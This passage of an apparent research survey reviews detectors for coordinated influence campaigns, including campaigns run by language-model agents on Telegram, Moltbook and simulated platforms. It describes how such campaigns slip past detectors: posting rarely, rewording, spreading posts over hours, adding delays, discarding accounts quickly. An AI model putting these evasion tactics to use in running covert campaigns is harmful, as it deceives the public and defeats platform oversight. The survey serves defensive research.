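For China, the model's macro-F1 was 58%, little better than the 49% that would come from labelling every account organic. That baseline would score about 98% on organic accounts and zero on campaign accounts, so a macro-F1 of 58% implies an F1 of only about 20% for campaign accounts. Their rarity cannot fully explain the result, since campaign accounts were even rarer in the Cuban data. The earlier study of link sharing found that some Chinese and Iranian campaigns showed little coordination over short periods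 in the links they shared, so patterns learned from other countries may have fitted them poorly.

The scores also depended on the type of evidence used. In the random split for China, a version of the model without text scored 91%, and one without the graph scored 57%. On Iran, adding text raised the score from 84% to 97%. A detector could lose the accuracy it gains from text if operators use a language model to change their accounts' writing style.

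Even this test is easier than detecting a new campaign on another platform. All six countries' data came from Twitter, which had labelled the campaign accounts, and the researchers drew the organic accounts from the same collection.

A few confirmed accounts from a new country can improve detection there. When Minici and colleagues trained the model on the other five countries and then on 0.1% of the new country's training data, average macro-F1 rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. For most countries, that 0.1% is between two and 14 accounts. For Russia it is less than one, so the experiment must have rounded up. But the researchers reduced only the training set. If they kept the separate tuning set at its full size, the model benefited from many more labels than that.

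The next table brings the three tests together, with scores as percentages.

| Method | New accounts in known campaigns | Later period | New campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused graph and node2vec, Luceri and colleagues | F1 78 | F1 above 70 by 2017, a fall of less than 8 points | Not tested |
| ALETHEIA | F1 96 on Reddit, 98 on X | Forecasts of links only | Not tested |
| IOHunter | Macro-F1 96 | Not tested | Macro-F1 79, a fall of 17 points |
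| t-CANE | Macro-F1 83 for China, 90 for Iran | Not tested | Not tested |
| BotCF | F1 88 on TwiBot-20, 58 on TwiBot-22 (bots, not campaigns) | Not tested | Not tested |

The size of a drop within one row is more informative than a comparison between rows, because datasets with the same name can differ greatly. For example, Luceri and colleagues list 209 Iranian campaign accounts, while the figures in Minici and colleagues imply about 4,200.

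### Detection without labels

If labels from old campaigns transfer poorly, an analyst might do without them. Liu, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns*, treat campaign accounts as anomalies. Their method, TENSOR, uses the timing and text of posts rather than a graph. It learns how likely an account is to post at each moment, given its earlier posts, and gives a high score to accounts whose posting times are improbable. A language model also assesses from each account's posts whether the account belongs to an influence operation, and TENSOR raises the scores of those it flags.

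| Dataset | Share of campaign accounts | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 48% | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| UAE | 33% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Iran | 14% | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Russia | 12% | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| China | 2% | 0.93 | 0.57 |

TENSOR had its lowest AUC on the Egyptian data, where nearly half the accounts belonged to the campaign and so were hardly anomalies. On the Chinese data, it found 47% of the campaign accounts with 84% precision, an F1 of 60%. IOHunter's score implies a much lower F1, roughly 20%, for a country absent from its training data. The comparison is only rough, because the two studies selected different Chinese accounts. Liu, Halder and colleagues also used labels to choose TENSOR's threshold for flagging accounts, and its unlabelled training data included other accounts from the same campaign.

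Most of the signal came from timing. Average precision over the five datasets was 0.65 with posting times alone, 0.29 with the language model's judgement alone, and 0.72 with both, compared with 0.23 for random scores. Some of the timing signal may again come from how the data were collected. The researchers limited campaign accounts to 100 posts a day to make the comparison fairer, but these accounts still had five to eight times as many posts on average as organic ones.

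One method that TENSOR outperformed divides accounts into two clusters by their posting patterns and flags the smaller one. On the Chinese data, its average AUC was 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across runs. When organic accounts greatly outnumbered campaign accounts, the method sometimes split the organic accounts and flagged the wrong group.

Campaign accounts are usually much rarer than in any of these datasets. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (Smith, Ehrett and Warren, 2024) added known campaign accounts to large collections of ordinary tweets on the same subject. Its method groups accounts that use the same hashtags and share weak warning signs, such as an empty profile, very frequent posting or an unusual app. It gives the most weight to hashtags used by an abnormal number of such accounts. The groups varied so much from run to run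 that the researchers averaged 20 or 40 runs.

| Subject | Share of campaign accounts | Average precision without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | 0.30% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Hong Kong | 0.21% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| US presidential debates | 0.05% | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.17% | 0.13 | 0.49 |

The results depended more on whether the warning signs fitted the campaign than on how rare the campaign accounts were. The signs alone gave an average precision of 0.41 for Xinjiang but less than 0.01 for Black Lives Matter, where the 121 campaign accounts belonged to Russia's Internet Research Agency. Even with labels, the method reached only 0.49 for Black Lives Matter, so the hashtags and warning signs did not contain enough information to separate these accounts well from the other 70,000.

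## Tests on accounts run by language models

Nearly all the accounts in those tests predate ChatGPT, so researchers testing detectors against newer kinds of campaign mostly create the campaigns themselves. It is much harder to provide a realistic population of ordinary accounts for those campaigns to hide among.

### Model-written campaigns among real Telegram channels

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) dealt with this problem by adding artificial campaigns to real data. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025. A Telegram channel is a feed that one publisher broadcasts to subscribers, and other channels can forward its posts. The channels wrote mainly in English or Russian, and about a fifth of their messages concerned the war in Gaza or the conflict between Israel and Iran.

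The researchers then used Qwen2.5-72B, a language model that anyone can download, to write posts for fake channels that existed only in their data. Each fake channel imitated the style of a real one. Every day it published ten ordinary posts about the news and, in most campaigns, four posts that pushed a fictional story. One story was that an invented relief group was diverting aid convoys.

The researchers generated 20 kinds of campaign, three times each. Each campaign had five, ten or twenty fake channels, which posted within five minutes of one another or over six hours. The channels either copied the same post, reworded it, published it in two languages or retold it in their borrowed styles. Some campaigns shared a link, some ran during the war of June 2025, and some spread vague rumours with no distinctive names. In two quiet campaigns, each channel pushed the story only once a day.

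Five detectors looked for pairs of matching posts, each using a different kind of match. The weight of the link between channels *i* and *j* is

w(i, j) = c(i, j) / √(n(i) × n(j))

where c(i, j) is the number of matching pairs and n(i) is the number of original posts by channel *i*. A channel's score is the sum of its five heaviest links. Without the division, large news channels outranked the campaign, because outlets that cover the same events publish many similar posts.

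The table gives each detector's AUC for ten-channel campaigns that shared no link.

| What counts as a match | Copied, within five minutes | Reworded, within five minutes | Reworded, over six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text within an hour | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Same link within an hour | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Posts in the same two-minute slots | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Similar wording within six hours | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
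| Similar meaning within six hours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Detectors based on identical text, links or timing each worked only if the campaign left that trace. The text detector fell to chance or slightly below when the campaign reworded its posts, and the timing detector did the same when the campaign spread its posts over six hours. The link detector had an AUC of 1.00 when the campaign shared a link and about 0.50 when it did not.

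Similar wording was a more robust signal, partly because reworded posts still contained the invented names. The AUC of the detector based on wording fell to 0.74 when the campaign spread vague rumours instead, and to 0.63 when the campaign had only five channels.

The last detector compares embeddings from a multilingual text model, which gives an English post and its Russian translation similar lists of numbers. Its AUC was 1.00 for all 18 campaigns that pushed their story four times a day, including those that used two languages and those that ran during the war. So rewording alone does not hide a campaign if its channels repeat the same message often enough.

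### Quiet campaigns

The same detector performed much worse on the two quiet campaigns. The table compares them with louder campaigns that used the same kind of vague rumour. In all four campaigns, ten channels posted over six hours.

| Campaign | AUC | Average precision | Share of the top ten that belonged to the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded, four times a day | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Retold in borrowed styles, four times a day | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
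| Reworded, once a day | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Retold in borrowed styles, once a day | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

With an AUC of 0.87, about 25 of the 195 real channels rank as more suspicious than a typical campaign channel. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels in each of the three versions of that campaign would find one campaign channel in total, while 30 channels chosen at random would include one or two.

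A rough calculation suggests why the quiet campaigns were so hard to find. In a loud campaign, each channel publishes 14 posts a day. If each of its four story posts matches one post from every other campaign channel, each link has a weight of 4/14, or 0.29, and the channel's five links add up to a score of 1.43. In a quiet campaign, each link has a weight of 1/11, or 0.09, and the score is 0.45. Antonakaki and Ioannidis scored 100 of the real channels over a week with no campaign in the data, and about a tenth of them scored above 0.44. So even if every rewrite matches, the channels in a quiet campaign score only about as high as the real channels that most resemble one another.

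The score also ignores which channels the links lead to. If ten quiet channels are one another's closest matches, community detection might group them even though none of their scores stands out. It would probably also group real channels that relay the same news agencies. None of the five detectors used community detection or graph embeddings, so the study doesn't show whether either would help.

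### Which real channels the detectors flagged

Antonakaki and Ioannidis compared false alarms by setting each detector's threshold to catch 80% of the campaign's channels. The meaning-based detector then flagged at most 0.3% of the real channels for loud campaigns, but 16.6%, or about 32 channels, for the quiet campaign in borrowed styles. It would also have caught eight of the quiet campaign's channels, so only about one in five flagged channels belonged to the campaign.

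The rate of false alarms varied by type of channel. The detector flagged 30% of channels with an alternative view of geopolitics, 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones and no Israeli ones.

The wording-based detector produced a very different pattern during the June war, flagging five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. The percentages are imprecise because there were so few Israeli channels, but they suggest that the choice of detector can determine which political group faces most of the false accusations.

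Channels that resembled one another because they relied on the same sources were most at risk of false alarms. Removing political content from the detector's inputs would not solve this, since channels relaying the same agency would still match on wording and timing. Before using such a detector, a platform could measure false alarms separately for each community, as this study did.

### Why detection failed inside the simulation

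Antonakaki and Ioannidis also placed campaigns in a simulation of the same Telegram channels. Twenty official and state-media channels replayed their real messages, and Qwen2.5-72B ran the other 100. For each of these, the model received the channel's description, eight of its old posts and a selection of recent messages from other channels. The researchers then added ten campaign channels.

None of the detectors worked in this setting. The meaning-based detector had an AUC between 0.57 and 0.61, even for the kind of reworded campaign it had detected perfectly in the real data. When set to catch 80% of the campaign channels, it also flagged 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels.

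One reason was that campaign channels now published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten. By the same rough calculation as before, this would lower a campaign channel's score from 1.43 to about 0.40, close to that of a quiet campaign. The scores of organic channels changed far more, with a median of 0.14 in the real data and 6.1 in the simulation, about 40 times higher. A score of 6.1 means that a channel and each of its five closest matches had, on average, more than one matching pair for every post they published.

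The simulated channels were so alike because one model wrote for all of them in response to the same news. About 52% of their posts concerned the conflicts, compared with 27% in the real data. The simulated channels also tended to forward the same items. One post spread to 12 of them, while the most widely forwarded real post reached six channels.

Changing the prompt helped only a little. In one trial, 52% of simulated posts were about the conflicts, compared with 19% of real ones. Giving the model example posts with a realistic mix of subjects reduced the simulated share to 40%, but also stating the correct share in the prompt did not lower it further.

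A detector's score in a simulation may therefore depend more on the background than on the detector. Here, the background made semantic detection perform much worse than it did among real channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that the same problem could arise on real platforms if more people use language models to write their posts.

In some runs, the researchers also let organic channels see the campaign's posts. In each of two runs with a reworded campaign, 15 organic channels restated its story in their own posts, but organic channels forwarded the campaign's posts only two to five times. A graph of forwards would therefore have shown very little of the campaign's influence.

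The meaning-based detector flagged 11 of these 15 persuaded channels in each run. It also flagged more than half of all organic channels, so about eight of the 15 would have been flagged anyway. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that channels influenced by a campaign are among those most likely to be mistaken for its members. This is plausible, since a channel that repeats a story will resemble the channels that started it, but the difference between 11 and eight is too small to show how much being persuaded increased the risk of being flagged.

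### Agents that know their teammates

Some researchers have used simulations to study how model-run accounts behave towards one another, without trying to detect them. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a network similar to X with ten campaign agents and 40 organic ones. The campaign agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag. Half of the organic agents shared the campaign agents' politics and half opposed those politics. Llama 3.3 70B ran all 50 agents.

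The researchers compared three versions of the campaign. In the first, each campaign agent knew only the goal. In the second, it also knew the names of its nine teammates. In the third, the agents reviewed their results every five rounds and received a joint strategy based on their suggestions.

| | Goal only | Teammates named | Joint strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of re-shares that stayed within the group | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
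| Share of comments that stayed within the group | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of the posts that members re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by organic agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Telling the agents who their teammates were made the group more close-knit, but a shared goal alone accounted for most of the cohesion. If an agent re-shared posts from the other 49 agents equally often, 18% of its re-shares would stay within the group. For agents that knew only the goal, the figure was 82%, presumably because posts with the campaign's hashtag served that goal whoever wrote them.

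Orlando and colleagues emphasise that the agents coordinated without explicit guidelines, but according to their appendix, the prompt naming the teammates also added explicit instructions for coordination. The increase from 0.82 to 0.96 may therefore be partly due to those instructions. The first version is better evidence of spontaneous coordination.

Groups with this many internal ties should be easy to find. Their re-shares were also more alike than those of organic agents, whose average similarity was 0.11, so a co-action graph might reveal them too. But Orlando and colleagues did not run a detector or tell the agents to hide. The agents' task was to make the hashtag as visible as possible, so they had every reason to promote one another openly. Their behavior when nobody is trying to catch them may resemble that of fox8 more than that of a careful operation.

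In the simulation, organic agents re-shared the coordinated agents' posts more often as those agents coordinated more closely. An operator who kept the agents apart to avoid detection might therefore lose some re-shares. To measure this trade-off, researchers would have to repeat the simulation with agents that try to avoid detection and record both their reach and a detector's recall. They would also need a larger network, because ten agents can quickly form ties with all of their teammates.

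### Moltbook, a social network of agents

Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit on which AI agents post and reply to one another, provides a large record of interactions outside a laboratory. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) turns 30 days of the site's activity in January and February 2026 into a temporal graph with 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts, 101,500 comments and 162,024 timed edges. About 3,100 of the edges record which posts appeared in a feed when the researchers checked it, and the rest record actions such as comments and votes.

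10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) analyses 228,684 posts by about 39,500 accounts, all from the site's first 17 days. The graph contains at most about a quarter of the site's posts, so some groups may look smaller or more loosely connected than they were.

Mukherjee and colleagues define a coordination episode as at least five agents commenting or voting on the same item within ten minutes. They merge overlapping windows into one episode. They found 5,479 episodes on posts, with an average of about nine agents and a duration of four minutes.

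This rule does not compare the burst with what chance would produce, so an ordinary popular post can easily qualify. Agents that check the site on a fixed schedule could also arrive together by accident. With a ten-minute window, requiring five agents instead of three unexpectedly increased the number of episodes from 5,010 to 5,479, perhaps because the looser rule merged separate bursts.

Posts with an episode received about six times as much engagement in their first five days as similar posts without one. Part of this difference comes from the definition of an episode, which requires at least five early actions on a post. The comparison therefore can't show how much attention the coordination attracted.

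The dataset's labels are also weak. An item counts as suspicious if Moltbook marked it as spam and several agents interacted with it in a short burst. An agent counts as suspicious if it repeatedly takes part in such bursts. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that the labels may include both false positives and false negatives, and nobody checked them by hand. A detector trained on them might learn little more than to reproduce Moltbook's spam filter and the burst rule. The researchers left training a detector to future work.

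The data link many agents to a person's X account, but this ownership information is of little use for labeling coordinated groups. The X account of Moltbook's creator is linked to 2,328 agents, about a fifth of the total. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, the creator made many of them to maintain and test the site, so they may have had no common purpose beyond that. No other X account is linked to more than four agents.

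Even with perfect labels for coordination, researchers could not use Moltbook to test whether a detector recognises AI control. Such a test needs reliable labels for both accounts run by people and accounts run by language models. Every account on Moltbook is supposed to be an agent, so a detector that labelled every account AI-operated would appear perfect.

10a Labs reports that people can post through agent accounts and cites an estimate that human influence may extend to most active accounts. It also found two spam campaigns that published thousands of posts in short bursts, with a peak of about 5,000 in one minute. The bursts are strong evidence of coordination, but a simple script could have produced them without any decision by a language model.

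### BotSim and IO Factory

Other researchers have simulated larger groups of bots. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined bots run by language models with real human users to create a dataset called BotSim-24. Detectors that worked on older bot datasets did worse on this one. This may be partly because the newer bots imitate people better, but the detectors may also have relied on habits specific to the older bots or their platforms.

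*Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) trains detectors on the real accounts of TwiBot-22 and tests them on four collections of simulated bots, including BotSim-24. The bots differ between training and testing, and the platform, the subjects and the way the data were recorded may differ too. A low score could result from any of these differences, and the design makes them hard to separate.

Telling bots from humans can also be too easy in a test. One of the four collections, made with the simulator OASIS, contained only bots, so the researchers added 1,000 human accounts. If the bots and humans come from different sources, a detector may learn to recognise the source instead of the bots. TeleTwin had the opposite problem because its simulated background resembled the campaign too closely.

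*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest simulation covered here, with up to 100,000 ordinary users and 10,000 campaign accounts on a platform based on OASIS. A central manager gave the campaign accounts private instructions, and the system recorded their actions and which posts reached which users. Schroeder and Cha, who co-wrote the January paper on AI swarms, also worked on *IO Factory*.

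IO Factory measures a campaign's influence and does not test detection. In its main experiments, with 10,000 ordinary users and 1,000 campaign accounts, the campaign moved simulated opinions by 0.13 to 0.34 points on a ten-point scale. The campaign accounts had a "coordinated posting score" of 1.000 in every run, but that score describes accounts already known to be coordinated. It doesn't show whether a detector could find them or how many ordinary users the detector would flag.

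The simulation could still help test detectors, because Olejnik and colleagues ran every experiment a second time without the campaign. Any account a detector flags in the second run is a false alarm. Real data rarely allow such a clear comparison. However, the result would depend on whether the simulated users differ from one another as much as real people do.

### The missing test

None of these studies tests the combination of methods that seems best suited to detecting AI-operated accounts when new ones keep appearing. As of December 2026, no published test has been found that uses an inductive temporal embedding to detect a social network campaign run by language models and with known member accounts.

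The closest test concerns fake product reviewers. In *TH-GNN*, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) built a graph of reviewers, reviews and products. Their model computes embeddings using attention that accounts for the timing of each edge, then combines them with the review text and the time between each account's reviews. In one set of tests, a language model invented reviewers, wrote 10 to 20 reviews for each and gave top ratings to the products it was promoting.

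The researchers trained the model on the first 70% of the period and tested it on the last 20%. Its mean F1 on these reviewers was 0.825, compared with 0.716 for a text-only detector. Because the model learns weights for types of node, it should be inductive, meaning it can score reviewers it has not seen. But splitting the data by time does not guarantee that the test reviewers were new, and the same kind of attack appeared in both training and testing.

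The results are also hard to reconcile with one another. The model detected about 83% of these fake reviewers and falsely flagged 4.4% of genuine ones. At the highest rate tested, 50 fakes per 1,000 genuine reviewers, it would flag about 42 fakes and 44 genuine reviewers, giving an F1 of 0.61. At the lowest rate, five per 1,000, F1 would be about 0.16. An average F1 of 0.825 is impossible unless the test data contained a much larger share of fakes or the false alarm rate was defined in an unusual way.

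Another doubt is that the text-only detector scored 0.71 on a dataset of film ratings without reviews, where it had no text to analyse. Until someone explains these figures, the study by Swarup and colleagues is weak evidence that temporal embeddings can detect accounts run by language models.

Several existing datasets could support a better test, but each lacks something.

| Data | Campaign membership | Ordinary accounts | Main obstacle |
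|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram channels, Antonakaki and Ioannidis | Known exactly | Real | The campaign's posts are not public |
| Simulated election campaign, Orlando and colleagues | Known exactly | Simulated | Only 50 accounts |
| Large simulation, Olejnik and colleagues | Known exactly | Simulated | The users may be too similar |
| BotSim-24, Qiao and colleagues | Bots are labelled | Real | The public sample is only a subset |
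| Moltbook, Mukherjee and colleagues | Unknown | Agents, some influenced by people | The labels rely on spam flags |
| fox8, Observatory on Social Media | 1,140 accounts, checked by hand | Real | Members that the search missed have no label |

The Telegram data are probably the best starting point because the background channels are real and it is certain which channels belong to the campaign. A graph of forwards would not be enough, since the campaign channels in the real data only published posts of their own. Researchers could add a timed edge whenever two channels published posts with similar meanings. Antonakaki and Ioannidis have released the labels and message identifiers, and offer the campaign generator to other researchers on request.

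With 20 kinds of campaign and three versions of each, researchers could train a model on some kinds and test it on others. They could calculate precision and recall after each new channel's first, fifth and twentieth posts. Comparing the results with those of the existing meaning-based detector would show whether the embedding improves detection, especially for quiet campaigns. Running the model on the same weeks without a campaign would reveal its false alarms.

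Every campaign channel is new, while most real channels in the data had been posting for months, so a model could score well on this test just by flagging new channels. Only about a dozen of the real channels first appear after the end of May, too few to measure how often the model would mistake an ordinary new channel for part of a campaign. Researchers would also have to collect many more new, real channels from the same period.

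## What a detected group says about intent and AI control

A detector that passed such a test would still return only a group of accounts that behave alike. An analyst would then have to work out whether the accounts are deceiving anyone and whether a language model runs them. The graph alone is often not enough to determine either.

### One network, several good divisions

Researchers usually check a community detection algorithm against separately recorded labels, such as the party each account supports. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, argue against treating such labels as the true communities. One of their examples is a karate club of 34 members that split after a dispute into two factions, which most studies treat as the right answer. They used a stochastic block model to score many ways of dividing the club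 in two, and found two distinct sets of good divisions. One resembled the factions, and the other, which scored higher, separated leaders from followers.

Neither division is wrong. Peel and colleagues prove that different processes, each with its own true groups, can produce exactly the same network, so no algorithm can tell from the links alone which process produced it. They also prove that all algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Finding campaigns is only a small subset of those problems, so one algorithm may still be best at it, but good results on other kinds of network don't show that it is.

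When an algorithm's groups don't match a platform's list of removed accounts, Peel and colleagues give three possible causes besides the algorithm itself, which most researchers would blame. The labels may have nothing to do with the links between accounts, for instance if the platform removed accounts that shared a payment card. The groups may reflect something else about the network, such as language. Or the graph may contain no detectable groups.

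A match can also be misleading. If all of a campaign's accounts write in Spanish and most organic accounts in the data write in English, an algorithm that only separates languages will seem to have found the campaign.

Even when a detected group is correct, we can't tell from it why each member belongs. One student in a karate club supported its president but joined the rival instructor's faction because he was two weeks from his black-belt exam and would otherwise have had to start again as a novice.

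### Groups that coordinate without deceiving

Several kinds of organic group can look like an influence operation in a co-action graph.

| Group | Why its accounts act together | What the graph shows | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | They agree to promote a new song | Bursts of reposts of the same posts | Public calls to join in |
| Activists | Organisers hand out links and hashtags | The same links and hashtags within minutes | A named organiser, members known offline |
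| News aggregators | Software copies the same news feeds | The same links all day, seconds apart | A stated owner and a labelled feed |
| Influence operation | An operator assigns the posts | Any of these patterns | A common operator whom the accounts conceal |

The evidence in the last column mostly comes from outside the graph. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Are we being manipulated?* (2026) explains that detection algorithms often find accounts that repeatedly share similar content at the same time, and that this pattern doesn't prove an intent to manipulate. Operators also copy real movements. One Russian campaign impersonated Black Lives Matter activists and closely imitated their communities.

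*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* also distinguishes intentional coordination from collective behaviour that emerges without a plan. Confusing the two affects some groups more than others. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that a detector tuned to quiet campaigns would disproportionately flag particular political communities.

### Whether timing and ties can reveal a language model

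Suppose a manager gives twenty employees a timetable of which account should comment on which post and when, and another operator gives the same timetable to a language model. If the employees and the model both follow it, the two logs contain the same accounts, targets and times, so any detector that uses only this information must give both operations the same score.

Extreme speed is an exception, because a model can act faster than people. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an agent on Moltbook that posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, 48% of them less than five seconds after the one before. Some comments of more than 500 characters arrived milliseconds apart. No person could type them that fast, but a simple script could have published them, as with Moltbook's spam bursts. An operator can also hide such speed by adding delays.

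A campaign can also combine human and AI activity. Olejnik and colleagues describe "cyborg propaganda", in which real people's accounts post AI-generated content under central direction. The timing and ties of these accounts come from people, even if a model wrote every word.

The best counterargument is that few operators would write a detailed timetable, because automation saves the most work when the model chooses what to do. Those choices may follow recognisable patterns. Data from Moltbook seem to support this. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site. Only 3.3% of interactions between agents were reciprocal, compared with 30–60% in many human communities, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts.

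However, these habits depended heavily on the agents' instructions. Moltbook's agents had no memory between sessions and regularly fetched a checklist from the site. After the site redesigned the checklist in March 2026, daily posts halved. On Chirper.ai, a similar network whose agents do have memory, *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that agents influenced one another and formed ties with similar agents much as people do. An operator who controls the instructions and memory can probably change many of the habits a detector has learned.

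Researchers disagree about which posting rhythm indicates a model. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the mean gap. Li reasoned that agents activate on a schedule and post regularly, while human prompting makes the timing irregular. By this measure, 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts seemed autonomous (below 0.5), 54.8% seemed influenced by people (above 1), and the rest were unclear.

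Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents had irregular timing, but took this as a sign of automation because the agents acted in rapid bursts, with about 26% of the gaps between actions shorter than a second. The two studies looked at different accounts, and Li left out comments, but Li's rule can still fail. For example, a script that publishes ten posts one second apart, pauses for four hours and repeats has a coefficient of variation of 3.0, so the rule would attribute its posts to human influence.

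Some independent evidence supports Li. After a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterward had irregular timing. This suggests that accounts with irregular timing had more attentive owners, though it doesn't show who chose their posts.

### A test of behavioural habits

In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) tested behavioural habits on about 12,000 Reddit users, including 99 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. They described each account by its "policy", which is how often it takes each action (such as starting a thread or replying) in each situation. A classifier trained on these policies reached a macro-F1 of 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for one trained on post text.

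The advantage was greatest for accounts with little history. With only an account's first three actions, the simplest kind of policy scored 91.4%, compared with 74.2% for text. The Russian accounts often began with several new threads in quick succession, while ordinary newcomers were more likely to reply to someone. This early detection is encouraging for a platform where new accounts keep arriving, although the classifier had trained on other accounts from the same campaign.

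But the campaign ran from 2015 to 2018, and Schneider and colleagues treat its accounts as run mainly by people. These accounts were about twice as likely as ordinary ones to post again within a minute (25.2% against 12.8%). The study is therefore good evidence that people following instructions have recognisable habits, but it doesn't provide a way to distinguish those people from a model.

The fox8 botnet, which did use ChatGPT, offers a more direct test. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) turned each account's history into two strings of symbols, one for actions such as posting, reposting and replying, and one for whether posts contained links, hashtags or images. They then measured how much each short segment differed from the account's earlier behaviour. The 1,140 bots and 1,140 people changed their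 actions by similar amounts, but the bots changed the content of their posts more than the people did.

A habit may still help an analyst recognise a particular operator or piece of software. To show that a habit indicates a language model, researchers would have to give the same campaign to a team of people and a team of models and compare the logs, which none of these studies did.

### How rare campaigns produce false accusations

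Even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent people if campaign accounts are rare enough. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's million accounts belong to a campaign, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. It flags 900 campaign accounts and 1% of the 999,000 organic accounts, or 9,990, so its precision is 900/10,890, about 8%.

| False-alarm rate | Campaign accounts flagged | Organic accounts flagged | Precision |
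|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Better recall would hardly improve precision. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector's precision would be only 9% even if it found all 1,000 campaign accounts.

A second kind of evidence can help much more. Suppose the platform runs a text detector on the 10,890 flagged accounts, and it flags 80% of the campaign accounts and 5% of the organic ones. That leaves 720 campaign accounts and about 500 organic ones, a precision of 59%. This assumes the two detectors' errors are unrelated. If most of the organic accounts belonged to volunteers who wrote their posts with the same AI tool, the text detector would probably flag most of them too.

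### Flagging groups instead of accounts

Suppose the million accounts fall into groups of 50, which gives 20 campaign groups and 19,980 organic ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first detector would flag an average of 45 accounts in each campaign group and one account in every two organic groups. If its errors were independent, a rule that selected groups with at least 25 flagged accounts would make almost no mistakes.

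The errors are unlikely to be independent, because members of a fan club tend to share the behaviour that gets them flagged. If one organic group in a thousand behaves this way, the rule will flag about 20 organic groups alongside the 20 campaign groups. Precision is then 50%, which is still much better than 8%, and an analyst has 40 groups to examine instead of 10,890 accounts.

Each mistake does more damage, however. Wrongly removing 50 users from different parts of a platform harms them, but their communities survive. Wrongly removing all 50 members of a tenants' association could silence one side of a local dispute and the people best placed to explain that the group was genuine.

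A flagged group may include accounts that aren't part of a campaign. If 40 of its 50 members are, penalizing the whole group punishes ten outsiders, some of whom may be people the campaign persuaded. An analyst can avoid this by using the group to decide which accounts to investigate, then gathering evidence on each one.

### Evidence from text

The text of posts can provide evidence of AI use that their timing and the ties between accounts can't, but detectors are less reliable on short posts. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) uses Pangram, a commercial detector that works best on texts of more than 100 words, and treats its results as estimates. The study also found that political campaigns are using AI more, so AI-written text is not in itself a sign of a covert operation.

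In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two language models impersonate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages to create more realistic training data. The detector that did best on the fox8 accounts had an AUC of 0.96 on single messages from this dataset, but only 0.72 on single messages from fox8. Averaging its scores over all of an account's messages raised the AUC on fox8 to 0.99, and using 20 messages per account gave about 0.97.

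Averaging works because a weak signal repeats across messages while much of the noise cancels out. If message scores were independent and followed bell curves, averaging 20 messages would raise an AUC of 0.72 to more than 0.99. The observed 0.97 is slightly lower, perhaps because messages from one account share a style and a subject. Under the same assumptions, averaging two messages would give an AUC of only about 0.80, so averaging would lose most of its benefit against an operator who discards accounts after two posts.

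The detectors were also worse at recognising text from the larger of the two models, and the best one for Chinese reached an AUC of only 0.73. The fox8 accounts date from 2023 and were in the dataset because they had revealed themselves as bots, so newer and more careful bots may be harder to detect. Trokhymovych and colleagues say platforms should not use the detectors to ban accounts automatically.

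Pooling messages from different accounts could help when each account posts very little, since fifty accounts with two posts each provide 100 messages on the same subject. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) combines a message detector's scores across users, time windows and topics. The method recovered clear campaign patterns in tests with GPT-written messages inserted into real message streams. It also found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in data from the 2024 US election.

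The election result is harder to interpret than the synthetic tests because ordinary users were also adopting AI tools. A high score for a topic may mean that many unconnected people used the same model to write about it. Pooling can also hide who is responsible, since a few very active AI-operated accounts could raise the score of a topic that hundreds of people are discussing.

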